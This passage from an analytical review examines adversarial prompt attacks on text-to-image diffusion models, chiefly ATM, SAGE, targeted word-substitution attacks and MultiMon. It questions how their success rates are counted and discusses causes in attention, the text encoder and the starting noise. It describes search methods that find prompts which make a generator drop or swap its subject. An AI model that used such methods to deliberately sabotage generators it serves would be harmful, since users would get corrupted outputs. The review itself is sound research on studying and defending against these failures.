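The fluency constraint does the most to keep the prompt recognisable, but it lowers the success rate by about ten percentage points. Du and colleagues explain the weaker effect of the BERTScore constraint by noting that BERTScore compares words one by one and takes little account of their order. The table also shows how much the headline success rate depends on what counts as a small edit. Without constraints, the attack succeeds on more than nine subjects in ten, but the prompts it produces have little to do with the originals.

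Changing the sampler, the rule that turns each noise prediction into a slightly cleaner picture, made less difference. ATM succeeded on 81.2 per cent of long prompts with the DDIM sampler and 76.5 per cent with DPM-Solver, so the weakness is not specific to one sampler.

### Whether one failure in a hundred is enough

The success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the 1,000 classes. ATM samples 100 prompts for each class, but Du and colleagues don't state how many must fail for the attack on that class to count as successful. Dividing by classes rather than prompts suggests that one failure may be enough.

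If a subject goes wrong on 2 per cent of seeds whatever the wording, 100 pictures will include at least one failure about 87 per cent of the time. Counting a subject as broken after a single failure would therefore include most such subjects, even though the edits had no effect.

As a separate check, Du and colleagues added two other classifiers in case CLIP was mislabelling good pictures, and counted an attack as a failure if any of the three still recognised the subject. On unaltered short prompts, CLIP alone was right 82.0 per cent of the time and at least one of the three was right 92.3 per cent, so the extra classifiers corrected more than half of CLIP's mistakes. Yet the attack's success rate on short prompts stayed at 91.1 per cent. This is easier to explain if one bad picture out of a hundred was enough for the attack to succeed on a class than if each class was judged on a single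 picture, because a class with many apparent failures can lose some of them and still count.

Other figures fit this less well. CLIP mislabelled 21.2 per cent of the pictures made from unaltered long prompts. At that rate, a hundred random edits per class should produce at least one mistake for a large share of classes, unless the mistakes were concentrated in a few difficult ones, but random edits succeeded for only 41.4 per cent. Perhaps the random method had fewer tries, in which case its comparison with ATM was unfair. In the check with three classifiers, Du and colleagues give the long-prompt rate as 81.8 per cent and call it unchanged from 81.2, but a stricter rule cannot raise the rate on the same pictures.

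The published description doesn't settle the question. The safest reading of 91.1 per cent is that ATM found at least one failing prompt for that share of subjects, not that an ATM prompt fails 91.1 per cent of the time. Du and colleagues could have estimated how often the prompts fail, since they generated 50 pictures per class from attack prompts, but they used those pictures to compute FID and a related quality score. *Asymmetric Bias in Text-to-Image Generation with Adversarial Attacks (2023)*, a later study of swapping one object for another, ran each attack ten times per pair of objects and drew five pictures per attack prompt, which helps to distinguish a regular failure from one caused by a single seed.

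The classifier results also provide the baseline missing from the main table. CLIP mislabels 18.0 per cent of the pictures for unaltered short prompts, so some subjects were already failing before ATM changed the prompts. These may be subjects that Stable Diffusion draws badly or that CLIP confuses with similar classes. The choice of classifier can make a much larger difference. Six of the seven that Du and colleagues tried were right on 77 to 84 per cent of the pictures for unaltered short prompts, but the seventh, a standard network called ResNet-50, was right on only 10.7 per cent. They left it out of the vote without explaining why.

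### When the label changes but the subject is still there

A classifier of this kind gives its highest score to a single class, which is a problem when a prompt names two things. One published attack changes "a photo of an American black bear" to "a photo of an American black bear and a panda". If the generator correctly draws both animals but CLIP scores the panda higher, ATM still records a success, even though the bear is in the picture.

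Adding more classifiers doesn't solve this, because all three may pick the panda. The margin loss doesn't distinguish the cases either, since it rewards any rise in a rival class's score, whether or not the original subject disappears. A better test would check for the bear and the panda separately. Without such a test, the 91.1 per cent figure combines four outcomes: omission, fusion, a change of meaning, and good pictures. The high rate for random changes to short prompts suggests that the last group may be large, but nobody can work out its size from the published figures.

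Long prompts have a different problem, because the mask protects only the subject noun and ATM can rewrite the description around it. In the published examples, "conch snails" becomes "conch sharks", a "cornet musical instrument" becomes a "cornet keyboard", and a "couch of furniture" becomes a "couch of weapons". The prompt for a warthog opens with "a wild pig species", which ATM turns into "a wild rhino species". These edits change few words, but the edited prompts describe different objects, so a picture of a rhinoceros would be a reasonable result for the last one.

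Other attack prompts are barely English. Once altered, the hourglass prompt describes "two renfrepanels" and sunlight flowing through a cave. Some edits are milder, such as changing "a large, mounted cannon" to "a large, hand cannon", but even this one changes the kind of weapon.

The examples show that real failures occur, such as a feather in the shape of a salmon when the prompt asked for a salmon and a feather. But the attack's success rate doesn't measure how often a user should expect them.

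### Four proposed explanations

Du and colleagues sorted the attack prompts by type of failure and proposed a cause for each. They call these causes patterns, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

#### Subjects that take shape sooner

When "peafowl" replaced "peak" in a description of a mountain, the bird appeared and the mountain vanished. Du and colleagues suggest that the peafowl takes shape sooner during the removal of noise and claims the outline before the mountain can form. To measure this, they compared the unfinished picture at each step with the final one, using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures:

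s(t) = SSIM(picture at step t, final picture)

v(t) ≈ s(t) − s(t + 1)

Steps count down from 49 to 0, so v(t) is the gain in similarity from one step to the next. *Stable Diffusion is Unstable* reports this gain for 1,000 pictures of different classes that all started from the same noise. Some came to resemble their final versions much earlier than others. A second measure of visual similarity, LPIPS, gave the same general result.

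The speeds differ, but that doesn't show that the difference makes a subject disappear. The evidence for that link comes only from the mountain and the peafowl. A proper test would measure the speed of each subject on its own for many pairs, then check whether the slower one is usually missing from the picture of both. The measured speeds may also partly reflect the background. SSIM compares whole pictures, so a subject that usually appears against a plain background could score as fast because the background settles early.

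The formal statement of the pattern is also too strong, because it predicts that the slower subject will not be visible at all. Two subjects rarely have exactly the same speed, so Stable Diffusion should almost never draw both, but it sometimes does.

#### Subjects with a similar outline

Du and colleagues attribute the salmon-shaped feather to the similar outlines of salmon and feathers. In the early steps, the picture has only coarse shapes, and a long, tapering blob could become either a fish or a feather. If the prompt includes both, the generator may use one shape for the two.

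The researchers tested this by changing the prompt partway through. Stable Diffusion began with "a photo of a silver salmon", and after about 8 of the 50 steps they switched to "a photo of a feather". (The first public version of the paper gives this as step 42, which agrees if the steps count down from 49.) The result was a feather built on the shape of the salmon, very similar to the image generated from "a photo of a silver salmon and a feather". When they switched to "a photo of a magician", nothing resembling a magician appeared.

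This is better evidence than any they offer for speed, because they intervened in the process and got the predicted result. It shows that the shape from the first few steps can survive a complete change of wording. They repeated the switch in both directions with four pairs (eel and rook, weasel and elephant, rhino and armadillo, sea lion and spaniel), and the model could generate each subject from the other's early shape.

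But Du and colleagues already knew that all these pairs fuse. Predicting fusion in new pairs would require a measure of the distance between two outlines and a threshold for how close they must be. The formal version of the pattern includes both, but Du and colleagues give no numbers for either. It also isn't obvious beforehand that a weasel and an elephant look alike. For a howler monkey and a snake, they had to propose an indirect resemblance, in which a trunk that comes with the monkey provides the snake-like shape. With that much freedom, one could find a shared outline in many pairs after seeing them fuse. They are more cautious in their conference slides, where they claim only that similar subjects will fuse "with a certain probability".

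#### Words with two meanings

For "a photo of a bat and a ball", the attack works by changing the meaning of "bat". Du and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each of three prompts, which asked for a bat, a baseball bat, and a bat with a ball. They converted the pictures into CLIP vectors and compared the three groups using t-SNE, a method for drawing long vectors as points on a flat map.

Pictures of the animal lay closer to the text "a photo of a bat" than pictures of baseball bats did. The pictures for "a bat and a ball" spread so widely that they nearly surrounded both other groups. If the map is accurate, the added words produced a mixture of animals and baseball bats, and which one appeared depended partly on the seed. The map may be misleading, though, because t-SNE distorts distances and the size of a cluster has no fixed meaning. Counting how many of the 100 pictures contained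 an animal would have been simpler and more informative.

A stranger case is "a photo of a warthog and a traitor", for which Stable Diffusion drew something like a military vehicle or aircraft. "Warthog" is the nickname of an American attack aircraft, and the word "traitor" may have made the military meaning more likely. Again the results varied over 100 pictures, some close to the animal and others lacking its features. Most readers would not expect this second meaning, and "traitor", unlike "ball", doesn't make it more natural to them.

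#### Where the word stands

Du and colleagues first suspected that word position matters after testing two versions of a long prompt describing clogs. When they replaced "footwear", which comes before the word "clogs", with "pistol", the picture showed a pistol and no clogs. The clogs remained when they instead replaced "Dutch", which comes after "clogs", with "pistol".

Replacing "footwear" also removes far more information about clogs than replacing "Dutch", whatever the word order, because "footwear" names the kind of object to draw and "Dutch" only indicates where such shoes are common. To avoid this problem, Du and colleagues wrote "A photo of A, B and C" with a cat, a pistol and clogs in all six orders. The design is sound because it changes only the order, but they show one picture for each order and report no counts.

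Their formal statement is that for some nouns, replacing an earlier word removes the subject and replacing a later word does not, while for other nouns the opposite happens. One example of each would be enough to make this true, so it can't be used to predict which edit will remove the subject.

Du and colleagues listed word position with the other three patterns in the main text of the version they made public in June 2023. In the final conference version, the abstract and main text list three patterns, and word position appears only in the appendix. The abstract in the slides still mentions four patterns but lists only three. Moving word position to the appendix was reasonable given the evidence, though some later papers still credit the work with four patterns.

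The abstract's first version also said the attack worked "without compromising image quality", a phrase that the conference version dropped. The paper's own results count against that claim, because FID on short prompts rose from 18.51 to 30.09. However, FID can also rise because the expected subjects are missing, so the increase doesn't prove that the pictures look worse. The final appendix describes low-quality pictures as one of the attack's objectives.

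### Pictures from Midjourney and DALL-E 2

Du and colleagues also tried some of their prompts on the two commercial systems. They show results for 19 prompts on Midjourney, including "a photo of a zebra and a giraffe" and "a photo of a warthog and a traitor", and for 14 on DALL-E 2, including the salmon and the feather. They conclude from these results that the attack transfers, meaning that a prompt that fails on Stable Diffusion also fails on other systems.

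The pictures support the weaker claim that such prompts can also fail on other generators. Du and colleagues say they selected the prompts at random, but they don't give the number of trials, score the pictures or report a failure rate. They also don't show what Midjourney and DALL-E 2 drew for the original prompts, so a reader cannot tell whether the edits caused the failures.

Even a high failure rate would have several possible causes. Several of the short prompts pair two animals, and DALL-E 2 tended to mix the properties of two objects in hand-written tests that involved no attack on Stable Diffusion. Some of the long prompts would mislead any generator that followed them. Those tried on Midjourney include the "wild rhino species" prompt and one for clogs that now begins "A type of camouflage with a long, rigid beak". Measuring transfer requires a count of failures on the second system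 and a comparison with prompts that nobody selected for failing on the first. MultiMon, a later project, comes closer to this.

### Making a chosen object appear

ATM succeeds if the classifier picks any wrong class. Zhang, Liu and Wang (2024) took on the harder task of making Stable Diffusion 2.1 draw a particular object that the prompt never names, in *Revealing Vulnerabilities in Stable Diffusion via Targeted Attacks*. They took 100 prompts such as "A dalmatian is playfully chasing a ball in the park" and tried to steer each toward ten targets, including a cockerel, a pizza and a warplane. Their program could either replace words other than nouns or add five words at the end, but it could not use the target's name or the words closest to it in meaning.

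The method needs only the text encoder, not the image-generating network. It generates ten images of the target, converts them to CLIP vectors, and searches for words that bring the prompt's text vector close to those of the images.

| Prompt | Pictures showing the target | Prompt–target pairs with the target in at least one of ten pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| ATM, words replaced | 0.5% | 2.2% |
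| Targeted attack, words replaced | 25.7% | 44.8% |
| Targeted attack, five words added | 17.9% | 35.1% |

The low figures for ATM do not contradict its 91.1 per cent, because ATM wasn't designed to aim at a chosen object.

This is firmer evidence that wording can cause a failure. The unaltered prompts almost never produced the targets, so neither chance in the starting noise nor a general weakness at drawing dalmatians can explain a rise to 25.7 per cent. Using a specific target also makes the classifier less likely to count a good picture as a failure. However, the result does not show whether the dalmatian is still somewhere in the picture, and the classifier is again a CLIP model, the same kind of model that guided the search.

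The two columns also show how much the score depends on the counting rule. Allowing ten tries raises the attack's score from 25.7 to 44.8 per cent. In a companion experiment on artistic styles, unaltered prompts gave the target style in 3.7 per cent of pictures, but 17.5 per cent of pairs had it in at least one of ten pictures. That increase comes entirely from generating more pictures. ATM samples a hundred prompts per subject, so this effect could be even larger there.

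Many of the successful words referred indirectly to the target. Zhang and colleagues removed the words closest to each target from the search, but it still found "pollo", which is Spanish for "chicken". For a warplane it found "spitfire", and for a tractor "deere", from the name of a company that makes them. CLIP had learned these associations, though an English speaker might miss them. Attack prompts that CLIP itself classified as being about the target worked for 66.9 per cent of pairs, against 21.8 per cent for attack prompts in general. In these cases the generator roughly followed its text encoder, but it is surprising how much a few words at the end could outweigh the rest of the sentence.

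The kind of word replaced also mattered. Replacing only the verbs produced the target in 6.8 per cent of pictures, compared with 4.0 per cent for adjectives and adverbs and 2.4 per cent for prepositions. Replacing all of them together gave the full 25.7 per cent, far more than the sum of the three separate figures. The success rate also rose with the number of added words, from 1.6 per cent of pictures with one word to 17.9 per cent with five.

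Zhang and colleagues then looked at cross-attention maps. In 83.6 per cent of successful attacks with one added word, they could recognise the final object in a map from the first step. The sample is small, because adding one word worked on fewer than 5 per cent of pairs, and the researchers judged the maps by eye. Still, the finding agrees with the switch from salmon to feather, where the outline from the first few steps remained after the prompt changed. If the outcome is often settled this early, the cause must lie in the text vectors, the starting noise or how the two first interact. *CAHS-Attack (2025)*, which searches for harmful edits with a genetic algorithm and a tree search, attributes the problem to the CLIP text encoder.

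## Where the subject is lost: attention, text encoder and starting noise

If the first few steps often settle what a picture will show, a subject may be missing for any of three reasons. The text encoder may have produced vectors that describe the subject badly. The vectors may be adequate, but no region of the forming picture draws on them through cross-attention. Or the starting noise may lead towards a different picture. Researchers have looked for evidence of all three, mostly in versions of Stable Diffusion. Some only compared successful pictures with failed ones. Others changed one part of the process and checked whether the subject came back or disappeared, which is better evidence about the cause.

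### Heat maps for a giraffe and a zebra

In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) made a heat map for each word of a prompt, using a method called diffusion attentive attribution maps (DAAM). It enlarges the cross-attention scores from all layers and steps to the size of the picture and adds them up, so the bright areas are where attention to the word was strongest. To check the maps, they outlined the objects by hand in 200 pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.0. At the best setting, the area where map and outline overlapped was 58 to 65 per cent of their combined area.

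They then generated 1,000 pictures from prompts such as "a giraffe and a zebra" or "a cake and a bus". About half the prompts paired two things of the same kind. Three people looked at each picture and selected the objects they saw from a list. Both requested objects appeared in 52 per cent of the pictures for pairs of the same kind and 61 per cent for the others. The gap is modest but unlikely to be chance. Stable Diffusion still failed in 39 per cent of the pictures for dissimilar pairs, so similarity accounts for only a small part of the failures.

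The overlap between the two words' heat maps was much more closely related to success. Both objects appeared in 72 to 78 per cent of pictures when the maps overlapped little, and in 10 to 36 per cent when they overlapped heavily. This is a correlation, and the cause could run either way. If Stable Diffusion has drawn a giraffe and no zebra, the heat map for "zebra" may fall on the giraffe because nothing else in the picture looks more like a zebra. DAAM adds up the scores from all steps, including those after the zebra has dropped out, so its maps can't show whether the overlap or the loss of the zebra came first.

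Tang and colleagues did intervene in a smaller experiment on adjectives. They generated "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed", then changed "rusty" to "metallic" or "wooden" while reusing the attention maps from the first prompt to keep the layout fixed. The shed turned grey with "metallic" and wooden with "wooden". Because the attention weights were fixed, the change must have come from the text vectors. The map for "rusty" was broad, so it spread the content of the new adjective's vector over the whole scene. The examples are few and chosen for display, but they show how one changed word can alter things it doesn't describe.

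*Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) treats such maps as a useful signal but not as true outlines of objects. DAAM averages over all the attention heads, which are parallel copies of the mechanism within a layer. *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation* (2026) describes a way to find the heads that respond most to a particular concept.

### Strengthening the neglected word

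Every region can draw on any word, but nothing in Stable Diffusion ensures that every word has a region. Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, tried to supply the missing requirement. Their program intervenes during the first 25 of 50 steps. It reads the attention map for each subject word on a grid of 16 by 16 regions. It discards the marker that opens the text, which takes up much of the attention, and rescales the rest. It then smooths each map, so that one isolated bright region counts for less, and computes

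loss = max_s (1 − max A_s)

z′ = z − α · ∇loss

Here A_s is the smoothed map for subject s, z is the noisy grid, ∇loss is the gradient of the loss with respect to z, and α sets the size of the shift. Suppose the strongest region for "cat" has an attention of 0.7 and the strongest for "frog" has 0.1. The losses are 0.3 and 0.9, so the program uses the larger one and shifts the noisy grid to strengthen "frog". At the start, and again after 10 and 20 steps, it repeats the shift until every subject reaches a minimum attention (0.05, then 0.5, then 0.8) or it has made 20 attempts. The network and the text vectors stay the same.

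Chefer and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 276 two-subject prompts and 64 seeds per prompt. For a smaller selection of prompts, 65 people chose the best of four sets of pictures, each made by a different method from the same seeds. The researchers also used a captioning model to describe the pictures and CLIP to compare the descriptions with the prompts.

| Prompt | Votes for Attend-and-Excite | Votes for unmodified Stable Diffusion | Similarity of caption to prompt, without and with the method |
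|---|---|---|---|
| Two animals | 90.7% | 2.3% | 0.767, 0.806 |
| An animal and an object | 77.6% | 13.9% | 0.793, 0.830 |
| Two objects | 77.2% | 5.7% | 0.765, 0.811 |

People clearly preferred the adjusted pictures, but none of these figures measures how often a subject is missing, and the preferred set may still contain such pictures. CLIP's similarity score for the worse-drawn of the two subjects also improved by about 7 per cent or more. The better-drawn subject scored 2 to 3 per cent lower than in unmodified pictures, as one would expect if the two words compete for attention. The CLIP score can't reliably detect fusion, because a car shaped like a bird scores well as both.

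The experiment left the text encoder's vectors unchanged, so a frog that appears after the adjustment shows that they already held enough information to draw one. The effects of attention and starting noise are harder to separate, because the program makes its first change before Stable Diffusion has removed any noise. This in effect replaces the starting noise with a version that suits the prompt better.

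High attention is also not enough to produce an object. When Chefer and colleagues left out the smoothing, attention to the word "crown" was high on a small spot of a rabbit's head, but no full crown appeared. They also tried multiplying the existing attention to the subject words, a technique from the earlier editing method Prompt-to-Prompt, but this often failed to bring back the missing subject. If a subject has no place in the picture, it has no useful attention to amplify. *Repairing Catastrophic-Neglect in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Attention-Guided Feature Enhancement* (2024) still called Attend-and-Excite the state of the art for missing subjects a year later.

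### Pictures from the middle of the text encoder

In Diffusion Lens, Toker and colleagues intervened on the text vectors instead, generating images from the encoder's intermediate layers. When a prompt failed with the full encoder, they could check whether an earlier layer would have produced the right image.

In about 80 per cent of failures on simple prompts, at least one earlier layer of the text encoder gave a correct picture. For "a red oak tree and a green car", a middle layer gave the right picture and the last layer did not. When prompts about rare animals and famous people failed, earlier layers had rarely given a correct picture either, presumably because the encoder did not hold the information at all.

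Prompts with two coloured objects failed most often. Toker and colleagues took those for which at least 75 per cent of the final pictures were wrong and checked whether each object had ever appeared in its correct colour.

| Generator | At least one object never correct | Each object correct at some layer |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 70% | 30% |
| DeepFloyd | 40% | 60% |

"A black bird and a green bear" belongs in the middle column because the bear came out black at every layer. One possible reason is that "black bear" is a common phrase. "A green cat and a blue rocket" belongs in the last column because intermediate layers produced a correct green cat and a correct blue rocket, but in separate pictures. The encoder could represent each object with its colour but failed to combine them, so the last layers did not spoil a complete picture.

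In the experiment on prompts with two nouns, one object appeared at an early layer of DeepFloyd's text encoder but the other replaced it at a later layer in 11.9 per cent of cases. In some examples, the first object reappeared before the last layer.

The 80 per cent figure probably overstates how much the last layers destroy. Each failed picture had five or six counterparts from other layers, and only one of them had to be correct. If five such pictures each had a 25 per cent chance of being right, at least one would be right 76 per cent of the time. The judging was also uncertain. Annotators had instructions to lean towards a positive answer, and they agreed only moderately on whether one of two objects was present (a Cohen's kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). Testing one middle layer, chosen in advance, on new prompts would show whether the last layers do harm.

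### A search over words and noise

*Discovering Failure Modes of Text-Guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) presents SAGE, a program that can search either prompts or starting noise for failures. To find a failing prompt, SAGE starts with "A photo of a cat" and uses the language model LLaMA to generate at least 100 possible next words. It then adjusts an artificial word vector by gradient steps so that the cat disappears from the image, while keeping the vector close to one of LLaMA's suggestions. SAGE adds the nearest real word to the prompt and repeats the process for up to ten words. This makes the prompts far more readable than ATM's "two renfrepanels".

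When SAGE searches the noise, it keeps the prompt fixed and makes limited changes to the random values. The gradient fades over the many steps between the noise and the finished picture, so SAGE adds a shortcut from the noise to an intermediate step and removes it before drawing the final picture.

Several classifiers and an object detector check whether the image contains the cat. Liu and colleagues found that the search tended to exploit the classifiers' mistakes, so they added a classifier trained only on outlines. In a test with 40 repetitions, people confirmed 32.5 per cent of the failures found without this classifier and 77.5 per cent of those found with it. ATM relied on CLIP during its search and had no such safeguard.

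SAGE produced four kinds of finding:

- readable prompts for which the generator misses the subject or misrepresents the scene;
- starting noise that gives a distorted picture, even when the prompt changes;
- starting noise that gives a natural-looking background without the subject;
- artificial word vectors that, when added to a prompt, replace its subject with a chosen object.

The artificial vectors show how strongly one position in the text can influence the picture, but users cannot type them, so the readable prompts are more relevant to ordinary use. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, SAGE found a readable prompt that caused failures in 59.8 per cent of its searches, according to human judges. A search counted as successful if at least 10 of 100 pictures failed, which is a low threshold, but the average failure rate for the successful prompts was 67.5 per cent. That rate covers any serious mismatch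 with the prompt, while the automatic judges, which mainly checked for the subject, gave 45.4 per cent.

The most striking examples involve verbs. For "a photo of a cat tracking bears", 96 per cent of the pictures had no cat. When "fighting" replaced "and" in "a photo of a cat and fish", 97 per cent had no cat. Each prompt was used for about 100 pictures with random noise, so an unlucky seed can't explain these rates.

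It is less clear how much of the failure the verb caused, because Liu and colleagues don't give a failure rate for the version with "and", saying only that the cat and fish usually came out well. However, "a cat chasing dogs" failed 66 per cent of the time, and changing the verb to "playing with" cut the rate to 29 per cent. Both prompts name the same animals, so the difficulty of drawing a cat with dogs can't explain the difference.

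The researchers suggest several reasons. Stable Diffusion 2.1 treated "a cat fighting fish" as a request for fighting fish, a kind of fish, though version 1.5 did not. Other actions are rare in pictures or require the animal to be in an unusual pose. The researchers also suspect that the verb disrupts the text encoder. The vector for "cat", like the one for "bat" in "a photo of a bat and a ball", does not depend on the words after it, so if they are right, the later vectors must be outweighing it.

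For evidence about the encoder, they compared Stable Diffusion 2.1 with DeepFloyd, which uses T5-XXL. The table gives the average human-judged failure rates for five of their ten categories.

| Difficulty | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|
| Particular actions | 66.3% | 50.1% |
| Relation of noun and verb | 90.4% | 26.5% |
| Relation of noun and adjective | 91.5% | 31.4% |
| Subject and object merged | 78.9% | 42.6% |
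| One word dominates | 73.3% | 38.6% |

DeepFloyd did better in all five, with its smallest lead on actions. Its failures there were different, in that a third of its pictures contained all the main objects but in a strange or distorted form. This fits the idea that a better encoder keeps the subject in the picture, while the picture-forming network still has trouble with the pose. But the two systems also differ in many other ways, and the comparison favours DeepFloyd if the prompts came from searches on Stable Diffusion, as the published examples seem to have. A proper test would change only the encoder, but the picture-forming network would need retraining to use the new one.

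### How much depends on the seed

SAGE's searches of the noise succeeded even more often, with people confirming 80.7 per cent of the failures on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Liu and colleagues argue that most of this noise could occur in normal use, because its values pass a statistical test for a normal distribution. The test is weak evidence because it ignores how the values are arranged. Ordinary noise sorted from smallest to largest value would still pass, though no user would ever draw it by chance.

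Their test with random noise is more informative. They ran SAGE on 1,000 subjects, picked five common ones for which it quickly found failures (such as an umbrella and a car), and generated thousands of pictures of each from the simplest prompt. The subject was missing in 2.7 per cent of pictures from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 9.2 per cent from version 1.5 and 50.5 per cent from GLIDE. These rates are not typical, because the five subjects are unusually prone to failure. Still, some subjects go missing without any edit to the prompt, often enough to inflate an attack success rate like ATM's if one failed picture in a hundred counts as a success.

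Some seeds may be better than others across many prompts. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) describes a method for finding them. For each spatial relation, such as one object on top of another, it generates 80 pictures per seed, has a vision-language model check them, and ranks the seeds by accuracy. It does the same for prompts that ask for two to six objects. Part of any such ranking is luck. Even if every seed had a true success rate of 50 per cent, 80 pictures per seed would give most seeds observed rates between 39 and 61 per cent. To rule out luck, the best seeds would have to stay ahead on new prompts. *When Does High-CFG Diffusion Inversion Fail?* (Zeng, Hosoya and colleagues, 2026) summarises this work as showing that some seeds systematically improve pictures with several objects.

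Zeng and colleagues' own experiment suggests that a seed's quality depends heavily on the prompt. They gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the same ten seeds for each of 700 prompts, then tried to recover the starting noise from each picture and use it to redraw the picture. The prompt alone explained 38.9 per cent of the variation in how well this worked, and the seed alone 0.56 per cent. Most of the rest must come from particular combinations of prompt and seed, since the same combination always gives the same picture in this set-up. For "a plant against a wall", one seed allowed an almost exact reconstruction and another failed completely. The experiment measured reconstruction, so its percentages don't apply to missing subjects. But the pattern is compatible with *All Seeds Are Not Equal*, which ranks seeds separately for each relation and number of objects.

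### Prompts on the boundary between two subjects

For some prompts, the wording leaves the subject undecided and the seed determines which one appears. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization*, produced this effect by mixing the text vectors for a corgi and a bagel:

mixture = (1 − σ) · corgi + σ · bagel

They raised σ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and generated ten pictures at each step. Every model produced corgis at first and bagels at the end, but the range of σ in which both appeared varied between models.

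| Model | Share of bagel at which results varied |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 35–65% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 45–70% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 50–65% |
| Openjourney | 50–80% |
| Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 60–75% |

This intervention on the text vectors shows how a small shift can make the corgi disappear on some seeds and not others. The edges of the ranges are approximate, because a mixture that gives a bagel 10 per cent of the time will still produce ten corgis out of ten in about a third of trials.

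Zhao and colleagues then used such boundaries to identify models, so that customers can check whether a service is running a cheaper generator than it advertises. Their program adds eight tokens to an ordinary prompt and adjusts them until the prompt lies close to the target model's boundary. If r is the share of pictures that no longer match the original prompt, the consistency score is |2r − 1|. The score is 0 when exactly half the pictures deviate, which is defined as the greatest instability. The search aims for that rate, but it is not the rate measured for the finished prompts. A model passes as the target if it scores no higher than the target did.

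The average accuracy over the five models was 0.96, or 24 correct decisions out of 25. Every target model passed its own test, which is better than one would expect with fresh seeds. For a prompt that truly deviates half the time, a second set of ten pictures scores no higher than the first only about 65 per cent of the time, so all five models would pass in about one trial in nine. Using the same seeds for both measurements would explain the result, but a customer of a commercial service may not be able to set the seeds.

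The corgi and bagel mixtures suggest how a prompt can identify one model even though several generators share failures. At 40 per cent bagel, only Stable Diffusion 2.1 gives mixed results, but at 90 per cent all five models have lost the corgi. An edit that moves a prompt far past the boundary will fail on every model, while one that only just reaches it will affect only some. The identifying prompts are extreme cases because the program deliberately puts them at one model's boundary. A prompt that is unstable on only one model may still fail on others. One prompt for an apple made Stable Diffusion XL alternate between apples, shoes and buildings, while some of the other models drew apples every time and others consistently drew something else.

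Whether a failure transfers therefore depends on how transfer is measured. If any failure counts, the apple prompt may transfer, but failure rates would differ greatly between the models. Attack prompts are fairly specific to a model even without the step that moves them to the boundary, since the target model could be identified from them with an accuracy of 0.84. This makes the few Midjourney and DALL-E 2 pictures that Du and colleagues published even weaker evidence of how often failures transfer.

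Most of this evidence, including the 2026 results on reconstruction and boundary prompts, comes from models that generate images with a UNet. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* also tested PixArt-α, a diffusion transformer that predates the generators of 2025 and 2026. A diffusion transformer also receives text vectors, so a weak encoder could cause the same problem. Attend-and-Excite would need adapting for a diffusion transformer, because it works on the attention maps of one part of the UNet. Rates such as 96 per cent for "tracking" apply to one older model, and only a new test could show whether a current generator also loses the cat.

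## MultiMon: finding sentence pairs the generators cannot tell apart

ATM and SAGE start from a prompt that works and search for an edit that breaks it, which requires generating many images. MultiMon, introduced by Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, avoids most of this by looking for pairs of sentences that a text encoder represents almost identically. A language model then describes what the pairs have in common and writes new pairs that fit the description. Tong and colleagues tested the new prompts on several generators, including Midjourney, and counted the failures, so their results are better evidence about whether failures transfer between generators than the few images published for ATM.

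### Erroneous agreement

"A table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" need different pictures, so a generator that draws the same picture for both gets at least one wrong. Tong and colleagues call this erroneous agreement. MultiMon compares the sentences' CLIP vectors rather than the pictures, because some generators take over a minute to make a picture. It treats a pair as suspect if the vectors are nearly the same but the meanings differ.

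Tong and colleagues accept, though, that a generator could in principle use the small difference between two nearly identical vectors. Stable Diffusion also receives a vector for each token, not just one per sentence, and the vectors for the tokens after "with" differ between the two prompts about cups.

Two vectors can point in almost the same direction and still be easy to distinguish. Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *On Erroneous Agreements of CLIP Image Embeddings*, give the example of (10, 11, 12) and (12, 11, 10), which have a cosine similarity of about 0.989 although one rises and the other falls. They also tested pairs of photographs that differed only in whether an object was on the left or the right. CLIP's vectors for each pair had an average similarity above 0.99, and CLIP matched photographs to captions no better than chance (49.0 per cent). LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model built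 on the same CLIP image network, got 99.0 per cent right. Li and colleagues attribute part of the gap to LLaVA's use of separate vectors for patches of the picture, which CLIP's own comparison leaves out. Stable Diffusion may have a similar advantage, because it uses a vector for every token rather than CLIP's single vector for a sentence.

Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) also found direct evidence that CLIP's single vector loses information. In *Text encoders bottleneck compositionality in contrastive vision-language models*, they trained a language model to reconstruct captions from it. With the larger of two CLIP versions, the model recovered 71.6 per cent of captions like "a cat yawning", but only 7.8 per cent of captions like "a cat that is not yawning" and 3.0 per cent of captions like "two cats". One wrong word counted as a failure, and because the model tended to add details, it recovered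 even plain captions like "a cat" only 33.0 per cent of the time. But a T5 encoder trained for this task reached 92.9 per cent on captions without numbers or negation, compared with 28.5 per cent for CLIP, so a single vector can hold much more of a sentence than CLIP's does.

High similarity is a good reason to suspect a pair of prompts, but only the pictures can confirm a failure.

### From 150 pairs to a description

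MultiMon first searches a large collection of sentences for suspect pairs, a step called scraping. Tong and colleagues searched SNLI, a dataset for testing whether programs can draw inferences from text, and the captions of MS-COCO, a set of photographs. The program scores the similarity of each pair with CLIP and with DistilRoBERTa, a language model trained only on text. It discards pairs that DistilRoBERTa scores at 0.7 or above, then keeps the 150 remaining pairs with the highest CLIP scores. The two sentences about cups would pass if CLIP scores them as very similar and DistilRoBERTa does not.

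Tong and colleagues set a strict limit of 0.7 to exclude sentences that mean the same thing. They acknowledge that it also excludes many pairs with different meanings. In particular, MultiMon will not find a pair if both models fail to detect the difference in meaning.

The 616,767 MS-COCO sentences form about 190 billion possible pairs. Some 2.1 million of these, or roughly one in 90,000, counted as erroneous agreements. Tong and colleagues used only 150 of them because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once.

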